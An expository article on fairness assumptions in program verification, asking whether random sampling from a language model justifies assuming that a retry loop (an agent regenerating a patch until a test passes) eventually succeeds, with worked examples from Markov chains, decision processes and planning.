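# Does random sampling from a language model justify assuming that retries eventually succeed?

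## Fairness assumptions and sampled language-model output

In computer science, a fairness assumption is the premise that a system will eventually produce an outcome that remains possible. Proofs that a program eventually finishes its task often rest on one, because in theory the program may take the wrong branch every time. Researchers developed the idea for computer networks and for programs that share a processor. It is now relevant to software built around large language models, which write text and code one small piece at a time and pick each piece partly at random. The same request can fail on one try and succeed on the next, so developers often put the model inside a retry loop, which repeats the request until an attempt passes some check. The usual defence of such a loop is that if each attempt has a chance above zero of being right, one eventually will be. Whether that argument justifies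 the fairness assumption, or only something weaker, depends on what the assumption was meant to do.

### Liveness and the lossy channel

A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens: the message arrives, the program halts, the waiting customer gets a turn. A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave liveness an exact definition. Write α for a finite stretch of a run and β for an infinite continuation of it. Then P is a liveness property if

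for every α there is some β such that the run αβ satisfies P.

No observation can refute a liveness claim, because a program that has failed a million times may still succeed on the next try. A deadline such as "answer within ten seconds" is a safety property, because eleven seconds without an answer would refute it.

Testing therefore cannot show that a liveness property fails or that it holds on every run. People prove such properties instead, and the proofs need premises. The classic example is the alternating bit protocol, a scheme from the late 1960s for sending data over a channel that sometimes drops messages. Leslie Lamport describes it in the tutorial *Session 11 The Alternating Bit Protocol Part 1. Safety*. The sender attaches a single bit to each message and resends the message until it receives an acknowledgement with the same bit. Then it flips the bit and starts on the next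 message. The receiver keeps sending back the bit of the last message it accepted, and it can tell a new message from a repeat because the bit has changed.

A message cannot arrive if the channel drops every copy, so, as van Glabbeek (2019) points out in *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems*, no protocol can guarantee delivery unless one assumes that attempts to transmit will not fail forever. Anyone who refuses the assumption has to reject all such protocols, whether or not their logic is correct, and loses the chance to find mistakes that have nothing to do with a channel that never delivers. People who verify protocols therefore make the assumption and accept a conditional result. Van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018), in *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, explain that the property holds as long as the system behaves fairly, and that "all bets are off" when it does not.

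### Weak and strong fairness

Lamport's model represents message loss in the channel as a separate process that only removes messages from the queues. The model doesn't specify when or how often this process acts. That choice is nondeterministic, which means it has no probability, not even an unknown one. A proof therefore has to cover every way of choosing, including the way an enemy would choose. A fairness assumption excludes some of the infinite runs that the model allows.

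Weak fairness assumes that if an action is continuously possible from some point on, it happens infinitely often. It excludes runs that violate this condition. Van Glabbeek and Höfner illustrate it with two threads that share a variable y, which starts at 1. One thread repeatedly adds 1 to y as long as y is positive, and the other sets y to 0 once. The run "add, add, add, …" violates weak fairness because the reset is always available but never happens. The run "add, add, reset" satisfies it because no action is available after the reset.

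An option is often available only intermittently. *Linear-Time Properties*, a chapter of Baier and Katoen's (2008) textbook on model checking, describes two processes that need the same lock. Process 2 requests the lock and waits, while process 1 repeatedly requests, takes, and releases it, forever. Process 2 could take the lock whenever it is free, but not while process 1 holds it. Because the option is never continuously available, the run satisfies weak fairness even though process 2 waits forever. The run violates strong fairness, which requires that whatever is possible infinitely often happens infinitely often. A run in which the two processes take turns satisfies both requirements.

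In the notation of temporal logic, which Katoen (2019), in *Model Checking Lecture #14*, uses for the purpose, the two constraints are

strong fairness: □◇ available → □◇ taken

weak fairness: ◇□ available → □◇ taken

The box □ means "at every point from here on" and the diamond ◇ means "at some point from here on", so □◇ means "infinitely often" and ◇□ means "always, after some point". Strong fairness means that if the action is available infinitely often, the system takes it infinitely often. Every strongly fair run is also weakly fair, but the lock example shows that the converse fails.

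Strong fairness does not guarantee that a process will take an action that is never available to it. If process 2 never asks for the lock, taking the lock is never an available action. The left side of the arrow is then false, so the run counts as strongly fair even though process 2 never gets in.

It also matters which action the assumption covers, as the second half of Lamport's tutorial shows (Lamport, in *Session 11 The Alternating Bit Protocol Part 2. Liveness*). Lamport first required weak fairness of the sender and the receiver, each as a whole, and ran TLC, a program that searches a model for runs that violate a property. TLC found a cycle of four states. Each side sends a message, then both messages leave the queues, the acknowledgement because the channel drops it, and the system returns to its starting state. Both sides act infinitely often, so the run satisfies the fairness requirement,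 but the sender never gets past its first message. Requiring strong fairness of the two sides allowed the same failing runs, since each side can always send and always does. Lamport solved the problem by splitting each side into a sending process and a receiving process, and requiring weak fairness of the sending and strong fairness of the receiving. An AI agent that keeps producing attempts is in the same position as the sender in that cycle. Its constant activity satisfies one fairness assumption, but concluding that it will eventually produce a correct attempt requires a different, much stronger one.

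Baier and Katoen justify making such an assumption about a real system by arguing that the runs it rules out usually arise only because the model leaves out details. A real semaphore (the device that hands out the lock) keeps the waiting processes in a queue or something like it, so process 2 is not passed over forever. The queue justifies the assumption, and a more detailed model could prove it. They also warn that if the fairness constraint is too strong, the proof skips runs that can really happen, and one of these may violate the property. With too weak a constraint, the proof may fail because of a run that would never occur in practice.

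A nondeterministic description of a language model leaves out a probability distribution that, unusually, the software itself defines.

### How a language model draws its output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

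P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a positive number called the temperature, which the user or developer sets. The sampling program makes one random draw from this distribution, appends the token to the text, and the model computes a new set of scores for the longer text. This goes on until the draw yields a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

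If a toy vocabulary has three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature T = 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at T = 2. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the highest-scoring token more likely to be drawn, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. The formula is undefined at T = 0, but by convention that setting means the program always takes the highest-scoring token, without a random draw.

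The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, because the exponential function is positive for every finite score. Every text within the length limit therefore also has a probability above zero, although many sampling programs then exclude unlikely tokens. The success probability, p, is the chance that the model produces a correct answer, and it equals the sum of these products over all correct texts. It may be very small, and nobody can compute it directly for any interesting task, but people can estimate it by running the model many times and counting the correct answers.

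### A patch that fails every time

Suppose an agent, meaning a language model inside a program that lets it read files and run commands, has to write a patch (a small code change) that makes a failing test pass. One attempt is one run of the model followed by one run of the test. If the test fails, the retry loop restores the original files and starts again from the same prompt, with no memory of earlier attempts. Each attempt passes with probability p = 0.02. For now, assume that the test accepts all correct patches and no others.

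The retry loop can be drawn as a diagram with two states, "trying" and "passed", and two arrows, one from "trying" to "passed" and one from "trying" back to itself. *Progress, Fairness and Justness in Process Algebra* (van Glabbeek and Höfner, 2015) discusses almost the same diagram and observes that the system fails to reach "passed" only if it takes the arrow back to "trying" every time. The paper adds that weak fairness rules out such a run if success stays available while the system goes round the loop, but that strong fairness is needed if success becomes unavailable during each trip. The second case applies here, because success is unavailable while the test is running on a patch that is already wrong.

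Adding probabilities to the diagram gives a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. *Qualitative Properties in Markov Chains* (Katoen, 2006) defines such a chain as a finite or countably infinite set of states, a probability of starting in each state, and a probability P(s, s′) of jumping from s to s′ in one step for each pair of states s and s′. The probabilities of the jumps out of any one state add to 1. In the patch example, the jump from "trying" to "passed" has probability 0.02, the jump from "trying" to itself has probability 0.98, and "passed" leads only to itself. The probability of a finite run from a given starting state is the product of the probabilities of its jumps, so a run from "trying" begins with n failures with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is about 13 percent for n = 100.

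Two states are enough only because every attempt starts fresh. If the agent carried notes on its failures into the next prompt, the state would have to include them, and the 0.02 probability could change from one attempt to the next.

Random sampling does not rule out a run in which every attempt fails. Each attempt in that run is possible, and no rule of the sampling program forbids the run. Probability theory allows for such runs with the phrase "almost surely", which means "with probability one". A fair coin tossed forever will almost surely land heads at some point, yet the sequence of all tails is as legitimate as any other single sequence, though it has probability zero. The exceptions to an almost-sure claim have a total probability of zero but remain possible, whereas a fairness assumption excludes them.

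One argument for ignoring the run in which every retry fails is that sampling is random. The retry loop is a Markov chain with known features, and a theorem in Katoen's lecture states that such chains are almost surely strongly fair. On this view, random sampling provides fairness for the retry loop as a queue does for a semaphore, so fairness no longer has to be assumed without justification.

Van Glabbeek argues that assuming fairness is not justified by default. Fairness amounts to the belief that whoever tries something often enough will succeed, and he finds no support for that belief in what we know of the physical world. He considers the alternating bit protocol a justified exception. He gives two replies to the argument from probability. First, the chance of success may be positive at every try but shrink so fast that the total chance of ever succeeding stays below one. Second, people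 often draw an arrow in a model without knowing whether the event it represents can occur at all.

Engineers take the more practical view that only a numerical bound is useful. "Eventually" sets no deadline, and whoever pays for the attempts will stop at some point. The Bounded Retransmission Protocol, a variant of the alternating bit protocol that Philips introduced in the 1970s, resends a piece of data at most a fixed number of times. For the patch, the corresponding guarantee would specify a number of attempts and the probability that at least one passes. With 100 attempts and p = 0.02, that probability is 87 percent, but its accuracy depends on the estimate of p.

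## Why independent random choice is fair with probability one

Because every attempt at the patch starts fresh, the attempts are independent, meaning that the results so far do not change the odds of the next one. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so if every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, the first n attempts all fail with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.02, the chance that every attempt has failed is 13 percent after 100 attempts, 1.8 percent after 200 and 0.004 percent after 500. An endless run of failures begins with n failures for every n, so its probability is at most the chance of n failures in a row. Whenever p is above zero, that chance tends to zero as n grows. An endless run of failures therefore has probability zero, and the loop almost surely succeeds.

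Success would also keep recurring if, after each pass, the loop always moved on to another patch of the same difficulty. By the same calculation, for any m, the probability that every attempt after the m-th fails is zero. Because m is a whole number, there are only countably many such events, so the probability that at least one of them occurs is also zero. With probability one, then, the loop passes infinitely many times.

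This argument covers a single event that a program repeats under the same conditions. Most programs move through many states, and what can happen next depends on the current state, so the general result is about Markov chains.

### Every finite path recurs

Katoen teaches the result under the name "probabilistic choice as strong fairness". Take a Markov chain, a starting state s and any state t. A finite path from t is a finite sequence of states that begins with t and in which every jump has a probability above zero. Then, for runs that start in s,

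Pr(the run visits t infinitely often) = Pr(the run follows every finite path from t infinitely often)

So if a run returns to t infinitely often, it almost surely also takes every possible finite route out of t infinitely often. This holds even in chains with infinitely many states.

The three-step proof in Katoen's *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (2018) starts by fixing one finite path from t. The probability q that a run now in t follows this path is positive, because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers.

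Step 1 deals with runs that visit t infinitely often but never follow the chosen path. A trial starts when the run reaches t, and it succeeds if the next jumps follow the path. Each trial succeeds with probability q whatever happened earlier, because a Markov chain's next state depends only on its present one. The next trial starts at the first visit to t after the previous trial ends, so trials never overlap. A run that visits t infinitely often goes through infinitely many trials, and the probability that the first n trials take place and all fail is at most (1 − q)ⁿ. This tends to zero as n grows, as it did for the patch.

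Step 2 deals with runs that visit t infinitely often but follow the path only finitely many times. Each such run has some n for which it never follows the path after its n-th jump. Whatever state it is in then, the remainder is a run of the same chain that visits t infinitely often and never follows the path, which has probability zero by step 1. Summing over all possible states at that jump and over all n still gives zero.

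Step 3 extends the result from one path to all of them. A finite path is a finite list of states from a countable set, so there are countably many finite paths from t. A run neglects any given path with probability zero, so the probability that it neglects at least one is at most a countable sum of zeros, which is zero.

Step 3 would not work for infinite routes. A coin tossed forever can produce uncountably many sequences, each with probability zero, and any single run produces only one of them. Random choice almost surely produces every finite pattern, but it almost surely does not produce a particular infinite sequence chosen in advance.

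Katoen derives a corollary that has the same form as strong fairness. With probability one, the following holds for every state t and every state u that is reachable from t:

□◇ (visit t) → □◇ (visit u)

Strong fairness requires that a choice available infinitely often is also taken infinitely often. Baier and Kwiatkowska (1998), in *On the Verification of Qualitative Properties of Probabilistic Processes under Fairness Constraints*, define a general notion of fairness for probabilistic choice. They show that to prove a property holds with probability one, it is enough to consider the fair runs, because the unfair runs have a total probability of zero.

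The theorem also applies to unwelcome paths. In the endless series of patches, a streak of 100 failures has a 13 percent chance of starting at any given attempt, so such streaks almost surely occur infinitely often. So do streaks of 1,000 failures, although the chance of one starting at a given attempt is about two in a billion.

### Where a finite chain ends up

The theorem concerns runs that visit t infinitely often. If a chain has infinitely many states, a run may not visit any of them infinitely often, but an infinite run of a finite chain must visit at least one state infinitely often because there are only finitely many to visit. This lets us describe the long-term behavior of every finite chain.

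A set of states is strongly connected if a run can get from any state in the set to any other without leaving the set. A strongly connected component is a strongly connected set that is not part of a larger one. It is a bottom strongly connected component if no arrow leads out of it, so a run that enters it stays there forever. In the diagram for the patch, "passed" forms a bottom component by itself, but "trying" does not because it has an arrow to "passed".

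By Katoen's long-run theorem, a finite chain almost surely ends in a bottom strongly connected component and visits every state of that component infinitely often. To prove this, let T be the set of states that the run visits infinitely often. T is not empty, since the chain is finite. The run eventually stays in T and keeps visiting all of its states, so T is strongly connected. By the corollary, T almost surely contains every state reachable from it. No arrow then leads out of T, so T is a bottom component.

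Etessami, in *Analysis of Probabilistic Processes and Automata Theory*, gives an example with six states. From state 1 the chain jumps to state 2 with probability 1/3, to state 3 with probability 1/2 and to state 5 with probability 1/6. From state 2 it goes back to state 1 with probability 2/5, to state 3 with probability 1/5 and to state 5 with probability 2/5. States 3 and 4 lead only to themselves and each other, and so do states 5 and 6. A run can go back and forth between states 1 and 2 for a while, but almost surely it ends up in one of the two pairs. To find the chance of ending up in states 3 and 4, write x₁ for that chance from state 1 and x₂ for the chance from state 2. Then

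x₁ = x₂/3 + 1/2

x₂ = 2x₁/5 + 1/5

and solving the two equations gives x₁ = 17/26, or about 65 percent.

Katoen applies the long-run theorem to a retry loop that home networks use. In the Zeroconf protocol, a new device picks one of 65,024 addresses at random and broadcasts up to n messages to check whether another device is using it. If a reply arrives, the device picks again. If all n messages go unanswered, it keeps the address. The protocol does not rule out a run in which the device picks occupied addresses forever, but a path always leads from picking an address to keeping one, so such a run has probability zero. However, the theorem guarantees only that the device ends up in some bottom component, which may be one where it has kept an occupied address. If the address it picks is in use and each message goes unanswered with probability r, the device keeps that address with probability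 rⁿ.

A further theorem of Katoen's covers the case where only one ending counts as success. Suppose that the chain is finite and that a run which has reached the goal stays there. Then a run from s reaches the goal almost surely exactly when

the goal is reachable from every state that is reachable from s.

If the condition fails, some path leads from s to a state that cannot reach the goal. That path is finite, so it has a probability above zero, and the run misses the goal with at least that probability. If the condition holds, the run almost surely ends up in a bottom component. Every state in that component can reach the goal, and no arrow leads out of the component, so it must contain the goal.

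A program can check the condition by searching the diagram backward twice. The first search starts at the goal and finds every state that can lead to it. The second starts at the states the first search missed and finds every state that can lead to one of them. A run reaches the goal almost surely if it starts from a state that was neither missed by the first search nor found by the second. In Etessami's example with state 3 as the goal, the first search finds states 1 to 4 and misses 5 and 6. The second search finds 1 and 2, since both have arrows to 5, so only 3 and 4 remain. The running time is proportional to the size of the diagram.

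### Only the arrows matter

Neither search uses the probabilities on the arrows. The main lesson of Katoen's 2018 lecture is that, in a finite chain, whether an event of this kind has probability one depends only on which jumps are possible. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, call it well known that the exact values don't matter for checking a program in this sense. The loop for the patch almost surely succeeds with p = 0.02, and it would even if p were one in a trillion. If p is exactly zero, the arrow to "passed" disappears and the loop never succeeds. Changing the probabilities in Etessami's chain without removing an arrow would change the 17/26 but could not make it 0 or 1.

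The argument requires only that p is above zero, which makes it convenient for reasoning about a language model. However, its conclusion holds equally for loops with very different waiting times.

The lesson does not hold for infinite chains. Katoen's counterexample is a random walk on the numbers 0, 1, 2, …, where each step goes up with a fixed probability and otherwise down. The walk almost surely reaches 0 if the probability of going up is at most one half, but may never reach it if the probability is higher. With a 60 percent chance of going up, a walk that starts at 1 reaches 0 with probability two thirds. The possible transitions are the same in both cases, and 0 is always reachable from every number. The fairness theorem still holds, but it only applies to states visited infinitely often, and a walk that drifts upward visits each number only finitely often.

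The retry loop with a fixed prompt is a finite Markov chain, since the length limit leaves only finitely many possible texts. An agent that adds to its notes without limit has infinitely many states, so whether it eventually succeeds with probability one may depend on how likely the transitions are, not only on which ones are possible.

### When someone else chooses the prompt

Every choice so far has been a random draw. But in practice a user or another program decides what the prompt contains, and often nobody can assign probabilities to those decisions. A model of the whole system then needs both random and nondeterministic choices.

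The standard model is the Markov decision process. Each state has one or more available actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. A scheduler picks the action, possibly using the full history, and the next state is then drawn at random from that action's probabilities. *Model Checking Linear-Time Properties of Probabilistic Systems* (Baier, Größer and Ciesinski, 2009) lists several things that the scheduler's nondeterministic choice can represent, including the unknown order in which parallel processes act and an unpredictable environment such as a human user. A guarantee has to hold for every scheduler, which means assuming the worst about everything the model leaves unspecified.

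Many questions about probability have no answer without a scheduler. Baier's *Probabilistic Model Checking* describes two processes that share a resource, with an arbiter that tosses a fair coin to choose between them if both are waiting. Suppose that process 2 is waiting and process 1 is busy elsewhere. If the scheduler lets process 2 move first, process 2 gets the resource at once. If process 1 moves first, it also asks for the resource, the arbiter tosses the coin, and process 2 gets the resource within three steps with probability one half.

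Suppose that an adversary picks one of two prompts before every attempt at the patch, knowing the results of all earlier attempts. The plain prompt describes the bug correctly, and an attempt with it passes with probability 0.02. The misleading prompt points to the wrong file, and an attempt with it passes with probability 0.001. After a failure, the loop restores the files as before.

The adversary cannot prevent success. Each attempt fails with a probability of at most 0.999, whatever the order of the prompts, so the probability that n attempts all fail is at most 0.999ⁿ. This bound is still 90 percent after 100 attempts, but it falls to 0.7 percent after 5,000 and tends to zero. The argument assumes that there is a worst prompt. If the supply of ever more misleading prompts were endless, the chance of success might get arbitrarily close to zero, and then the bound would fail.

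Suppose we add a third prompt, so long that it leaves room for a reply of only ten tokens, and that no correct patch fits into ten tokens. An attempt with this prompt passes with probability zero, so the loop fails forever if the adversary always chooses it. Success remains reachable throughout, since the adversary could switch to the plain prompt at any moment. In a Markov chain, that would be enough for success with probability one, but it is not enough against a scheduler, whose choices need not be random and may never lead to success.

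A stricter condition replaces the one for Markov chains. It uses what Baier calls an end component, which is a set of states with one or more chosen actions for each. No random outcome of a chosen action leads out of the set, and the chosen actions connect every state in the set to every other. A scheduler can therefore keep a run inside an end component forever by picking only the chosen actions. Baier states the counterpart of the long-run theorem: under every scheduler, almost every infinite run eventually enters an end component and visits all its states infinitely often. This again follows from the calculation with repeated trials. If the scheduler picks the same action in the same state infinitely often, each possible result of that action almost surely occurs infinitely often, so the actions that keep recurring cannot lead out of the set of states that keep recurring.

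A run therefore reaches the goal almost surely under every scheduler exactly when no end component that avoids the goal is reachable from the start. If such a component is reachable, some scheduler can bring the run there with probability above zero and keep it there. Otherwise, almost every run ends in an end component that contains the goal. In the example, "trying" does not form an end component with the first two prompts, because both can lead to "passed", but it does form one when the third prompt is its only chosen action.

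The condition again depends only on the arrows, not on how much the adversary remembers. Etessami notes that in a finite decision process, some scheduler that uses only the present state is at least as good as any other at keeping a run away from a goal. An adversary who studies the whole record of failures therefore does no better than one who always picks the third prompt. This holds only if the state includes everything that affects the model's next draw, such as any notes in the prompt.

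### Schedulers that have to be fair

The adversary with the third prompt wins by never using the other two. Similarly, a scheduler for parallel processes could never give one of them a turn, and hardly any such system works under those conditions. Hart, Sharir and Pnueli therefore considered only fair schedulers in *Termination of Probabilistic Concurrent Programs* (1982; full version 1983). They modeled each process as a Markov chain over a shared, finite set of states, with a scheduler deciding which process moves next. They found necessary and sufficient conditions for the system to reach its goal almost surely under every fair schedule. A program can check these conditions, which also depend only on which jumps are possible.

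If fairness means that every process gets infinitely many turns, every fair schedule reaches the goal with probability one exactly when no reachable end component both avoids the goal and contains a move by every process. A scheduler could keep the system in such a component forever and still give every process infinitely many turns. In the other direction, if a fair schedule has a nonzero probability of missing the goal, the moves that recur forever when it misses form such a component.

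If each prompt counts as a process, the condition holds for all three prompts together. A set that includes a move with the plain prompt cannot keep the run away from "passed", because that prompt can lead there. An adversary who has to use the plain prompt infinitely often therefore loses almost surely. After k attempts with the plain prompt, the probability that every attempt has failed is at most 0.98ᵏ, however many attempts use other prompts in between.

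Making the adversary fair would not help if a prompt could do permanent damage. Suppose the third prompt were replaced by one that never leads to a correct patch but has a one in a thousand chance of making the agent delete the only copy of the files. A fair adversary could still use it 5,000 times before the first plain prompt, and the probability that the files were gone by then would be more than 99 percent. The state "files gone" is an end component in which all prompts remain available but none helps.

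Random sampling justifies fairness only for the model's own draws. The sampling program does not control whether a user ever sends the right prompt or the operating system ever runs the loop, so ruling out the cases where they never do still requires an assumption. Lengál, Lin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Fair Termination for Parameterized Probabilistic Concurrent Systems* that termination typically fails without fairness conditions on the scheduler. They studied families of systems with any number of processes. The usual condition, that every process gets infinitely many turns, was too weak for many of their examples because it lets a scheduler delay a process for any finite time. They instead used a stronger condition, which requires the delay to have some fixed limit that need not be known. With that condition, their program proved termination for several systems that need not terminate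 under the usual one.

Hart and colleagues also found tasks for which random choice does not help. For example, they proved that no fully symmetric randomised protocol can guarantee both that two processes never use a shared resource at the same time and that no process waits forever.

### Vardi's automata method

*Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs* (Vardi, 1985) gives a procedure for checking whether a program meets a requirement with probability one under every scheduler. The requirement can be anything that temporal logic can express, not just reaching a state. Vardi's model, which Courcoubetis and Yannakakis adopted, is a form of Markov decision process.

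The method builds an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate the requirement. An automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a run step by step and accepts or rejects it. It reads along as the program runs, and the method then determines whether any scheduler can give the accepted runs a probability above zero. If none can, the requirement holds with probability one under every scheduler. For the patch, the runs that violate the requirement are those that never reach "passed". The automaton only has to detect that state, and the remaining step is to search for an end component that avoids it.

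Other requirements are harder to check, such as completing infinitely many patches. In a bad run the passes eventually stop, and the usual kind of automaton accepts such a run by guessing which pass was the last. This is awkward when later draws are random, because the right guess depends on their outcome. Vardi's 1985 paper and Vardi and Wolper's *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification* (1986) showed that the check takes only polynomial time if the automaton stops guessing once it reaches an accepting state. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis later gave a simple way to turn any automaton of this type into one that stops guessing at that point.

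This requires a larger automaton. Vardi's general method could take triply exponential time (an exponential of an exponential of an exponential), and Vardi later found an error in a shortcut meant to reduce this. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis brought the time down to doubly exponential in the length of the requirement and quadratic in the size of the program. They also proved that no method can avoid doubly exponential growth in the worst case. In practice, requirements tend to be short and programs large, so the quadratic growth matters more.

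## Where probability one and a fairness constraint part

Vardi's method shows that a requirement holds with probability one, whereas a proof from a fairness assumption shows that it holds on every fair run. A fairness constraint fixes in advance which runs are ignored, whatever the requirement is, but each requirement that holds with probability one can still fail on its own set of runs, as long as that set has total probability zero. The two approaches support the same conclusions about a loop that only has to succeed once, at least while the number of states is finite, but they may support different conclusions about the order of results.

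### Reaching a goal

Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2020), in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, compare the two in automated planning. A planning program looks for a policy, which is a rule that picks the next action from what has happened so far, and some actions have several possible outcomes. Under what they call stochastic fairness, every outcome has a probability above zero, possibly unknown, and the policy has to meet its goal with probability one. State-action fairness is instead a constraint on single runs:

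if a run takes action a in state s infinitely often, then every possible outcome of a in s occurs infinitely often.

This is strong fairness applied to the outcomes of each action in each state.

Their first proposition is that, for a finite set of states and a policy that needs only finite memory, every state-action fair run reaches the goal exactly when a run reaches the goal with probability one. One direction follows from the fair runs having total probability one. If all of them reach the goal, a run reaches it with probability one.

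For the other direction, suppose that some fair run never reaches the goal. The policy and the states form a finite Markov chain. Because the run is fair, it enters a bottom strongly connected component and visits every state there, so the component cannot contain a goal state. A random run enters the same component with positive probability and then never reaches the goal.

Planners can therefore define strong-cyclic plans, which retry until they reach the goal, using either fairness or probability one. Likewise, a proof that the patch eventually passes can assume either strong fairness or random sampling, though under random sampling the patch is only guaranteed to pass with probability one.

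### Two passes in a row

Suppose the loop again moves on to an equally hard patch after each pass, and the developers will let the agent work unsupervised once it has passed twice in a row. Two given attempts both pass with probability 0.02², or 0.0004. If the attempts are split into consecutive, non-overlapping pairs, the probability that none of the first n pairs contains two passes is 0.9996ⁿ. This tends to zero as n grows, so the agent will almost surely pass twice in a row at some point. On average, this takes 2,550 attempts.

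A run that alternates fail, pass, fail, pass forever is strongly fair, because both outcomes occur infinitely often. But it never contains two passes in a row, so it violates the requirement, even though the requirement holds with probability one.

The example of Aminof and colleagues has the same structure. It has three states, l, m and r, and a single action, which leads from m to either l or r and from each of those back to m. In terms of the retry loop, m is the point where the program queries the model, l is a failure and r is a pass. The goal is to visit l and then visit it again two steps later, which means two failures in a row. Random choice achieves this almost surely, but the run l, m, r, m, l, m, r, m, … takes both arrows out of m infinitely often and never achieves it. No other policy can help, because there is only one action.

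The implication still holds in one direction. Aminof and colleagues show that whatever a finite-memory policy achieves on all fair runs, it also achieves with probability one, so a proof that assumes strong fairness also holds under independent sampling. The reverse fails because strong fairness makes only single steps recur, while Katoen's theorem shows that random choice makes every finite path recur.

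The difference could matter to a developer who tests the loop with a stub, a simple stand-in for the model that alternates between a stored bad patch and a stored good one. The stub is strongly fair, so everything proved from strong fairness applies to it. But a loop that stops only after two passes in a row would never stop with this stub.

Whether the alternating run is fair also depends on what the state records. If the state includes the last result, the run is unfair, because it queries after a pass infinitely often and never passes from that state. The run that repeats fail, fail, pass, pass is fair even with these larger states, but it never contains three passes in a row. For every k, there is a repeating sequence (a de Bruijn sequence) that contains each pattern of k + 1 results exactly once per cycle. It is fair for states that record the last k results, but it never contains k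 + 2 passes in a row, since that would repeat the pattern of k + 1 passes within one cycle.

If an agent adds every result to its notes, its state diagram is a tree of histories in which no state recurs. No choice comes up twice, so strong fairness no longer excludes even the run in which every attempt fails. Van Glabbeek and Höfner mention this as a possible drawback of applying strong fairness to single transitions, since unfolding a diagram into such a tree keeps the same possible runs but can change which of them are fair.

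### Errors in published proofs

Aminof and colleagues found that three planning papers confused the two notions: Patrizi, Lipovetzky and Geffner (2013), De Giacomo and Rubin (2018), and Camacho and McIlraith (2019). De Giacomo and Rubin were among those colleagues, so they were correcting their own earlier work.

All three papers build an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that meet the goal, run it alongside the planning problem, and look for a policy in the combined system, assuming state-action fairness there. Because each combined state pairs a planning state with an automaton state, this assumption is stronger than state-action fairness in the original problem, just as it was when the state recorded the last result. It excludes some runs that are fair in the original problem, so the algorithm may accept a policy that fails on one of them.

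To prove this, Aminof and colleagues chose a goal that every run in the three-state example meets except the alternating one. No policy meets this goal on all fair runs, yet the method reports a solution, whichever deterministic automaton it uses for the goal. The method never misses a real solution. Under stochastic fairness, it reports a solution exactly when one exists, because adding an automaton that only tracks the run doesn't change the random draws. In effect, the published algorithms solved the probabilistic problem, although the papers had stated the problem of meeting the goal on all fair runs.

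A similar mistake occurred in work on population protocols, a model of computing in which many identical simple devices meet in pairs and change their states. The pairs meet at random, and an earlier paper represented this randomness by strong fairness of every step. It justified this with the claim that some fair run satisfies a temporal formula exactly when the formula has a probability above zero under random meetings.

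Waldburger, Weil-Kennedy and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Hyperproperties for Population Protocols*, refute the claim with essentially the same three-state diagram. Step a leads from the first configuration to the second, and step b leads back. Step c leads from the first to the third, and step d leads back. The run that repeats a, b, c, d is fair but never contains the sequence a, b, a, b. Under random meetings, that sequence appears with probability one.

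They repair this by requiring that if a run visits a configuration infinitely often, every finite path from that configuration also occurs infinitely often. They thus assume what Katoen's theorem concludes. Under this requirement, a formula has probability one exactly when it holds on all fair runs, and the results of the earlier paper remain valid. Waldburger and colleagues could have worked with random meetings directly for ordinary formulas, but their formulas compare several runs and so need a definite set of runs to choose from.

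### Constraints that come closer to chance

No fairness constraint can exclude every set of runs that has probability zero. Each infinite sequence of coin tosses forms such a set on its own, so excluding them all would leave no runs. Van Glabbeek and Höfner make the same point about infinite trees of histories. In a tree that branches at every state, a run always has available some arrow from the set of arrows it never takes. If fairness applied to every set of arrows, every run would therefore be unfair. They prove that if only countably many sets are available in each state, every finite beginning of a run has a fair continuation.

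Extreme fairness, which Pnueli proposed in 1983, covers every set of transitions that a formula of first-order logic can define. There are only countably many formulas, so fair runs exist. Arons, Pnueli and Zuck describe extreme fairness as sound but incomplete in *Parameterized Verification by Probabilistic Abstraction*. Any property that holds on all extremely fair runs has probability one, but some properties with probability one fail on an extremely fair run. The alternating run is one such run. It is extremely fair because it takes every arrow in its diagram infinitely often, so it satisfies the constraint for every set of arrows.

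Pnueli and Zuck (1993), in *Probabilistic verification*, closed the gap with α-fairness, which also takes the past into account. If a program makes a random choice infinitely often at moments when some formula about the past is true, each outcome must occur infinitely often at such moments. The formula "the previous attempt passed" is true at every second attempt of the alternating run, but none of those attempts pass, so the run is not α-fair. An α-fair run contains two passes in a row infinitely often. Applying the constraint to "the previous two attempts passed" then gives three in a row infinitely often, and the same reasoning extends to any finite pattern. For finite-state programs, α-fairness is sound and complete.

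The drawback is that the constraint involves every formula about the past. A limited set is enough for any one property, but finding that set means rewriting the property in a normal form, and the computation this takes grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Arons and colleagues therefore use a simpler constraint, γ-fairness, which requires only that each outcome of a random choice occur infinitely often from every state where the program makes that choice infinitely often. On finite-state systems, γ-fairness is sound and complete for properties whose only temporal operators are "always" and "eventually". This follows from Pnueli and Zuck's earlier paper, *Probabilistic Verification by Tableaux* (1986). "The loop eventually passes" and "the loop passes infinitely often" use only these operators, so ordinary strong fairness is enough for what people usually want from a retry loop.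 "Two passes in a row" also needs the operator "next", unless the state records the previous result.

Arons and colleagues also describe how to replace chance with fairness in a proof. From time to time, a "planner" fixes the outcomes of the next k random choices, and an adversary makes the other choices. Any fixed pattern of k outcomes almost surely occurs infinitely often, so a property that holds whenever the planner steps in infinitely often has probability one. In their example, two processes keep choosing at random whether to raise or lower a shared number between 0 and 4. A planner that makes each process choose "lower" four times in a row is enough to prove that the number almost surely returns to 0 infinitely often. For the double pass, the planner would prescribe two passes.

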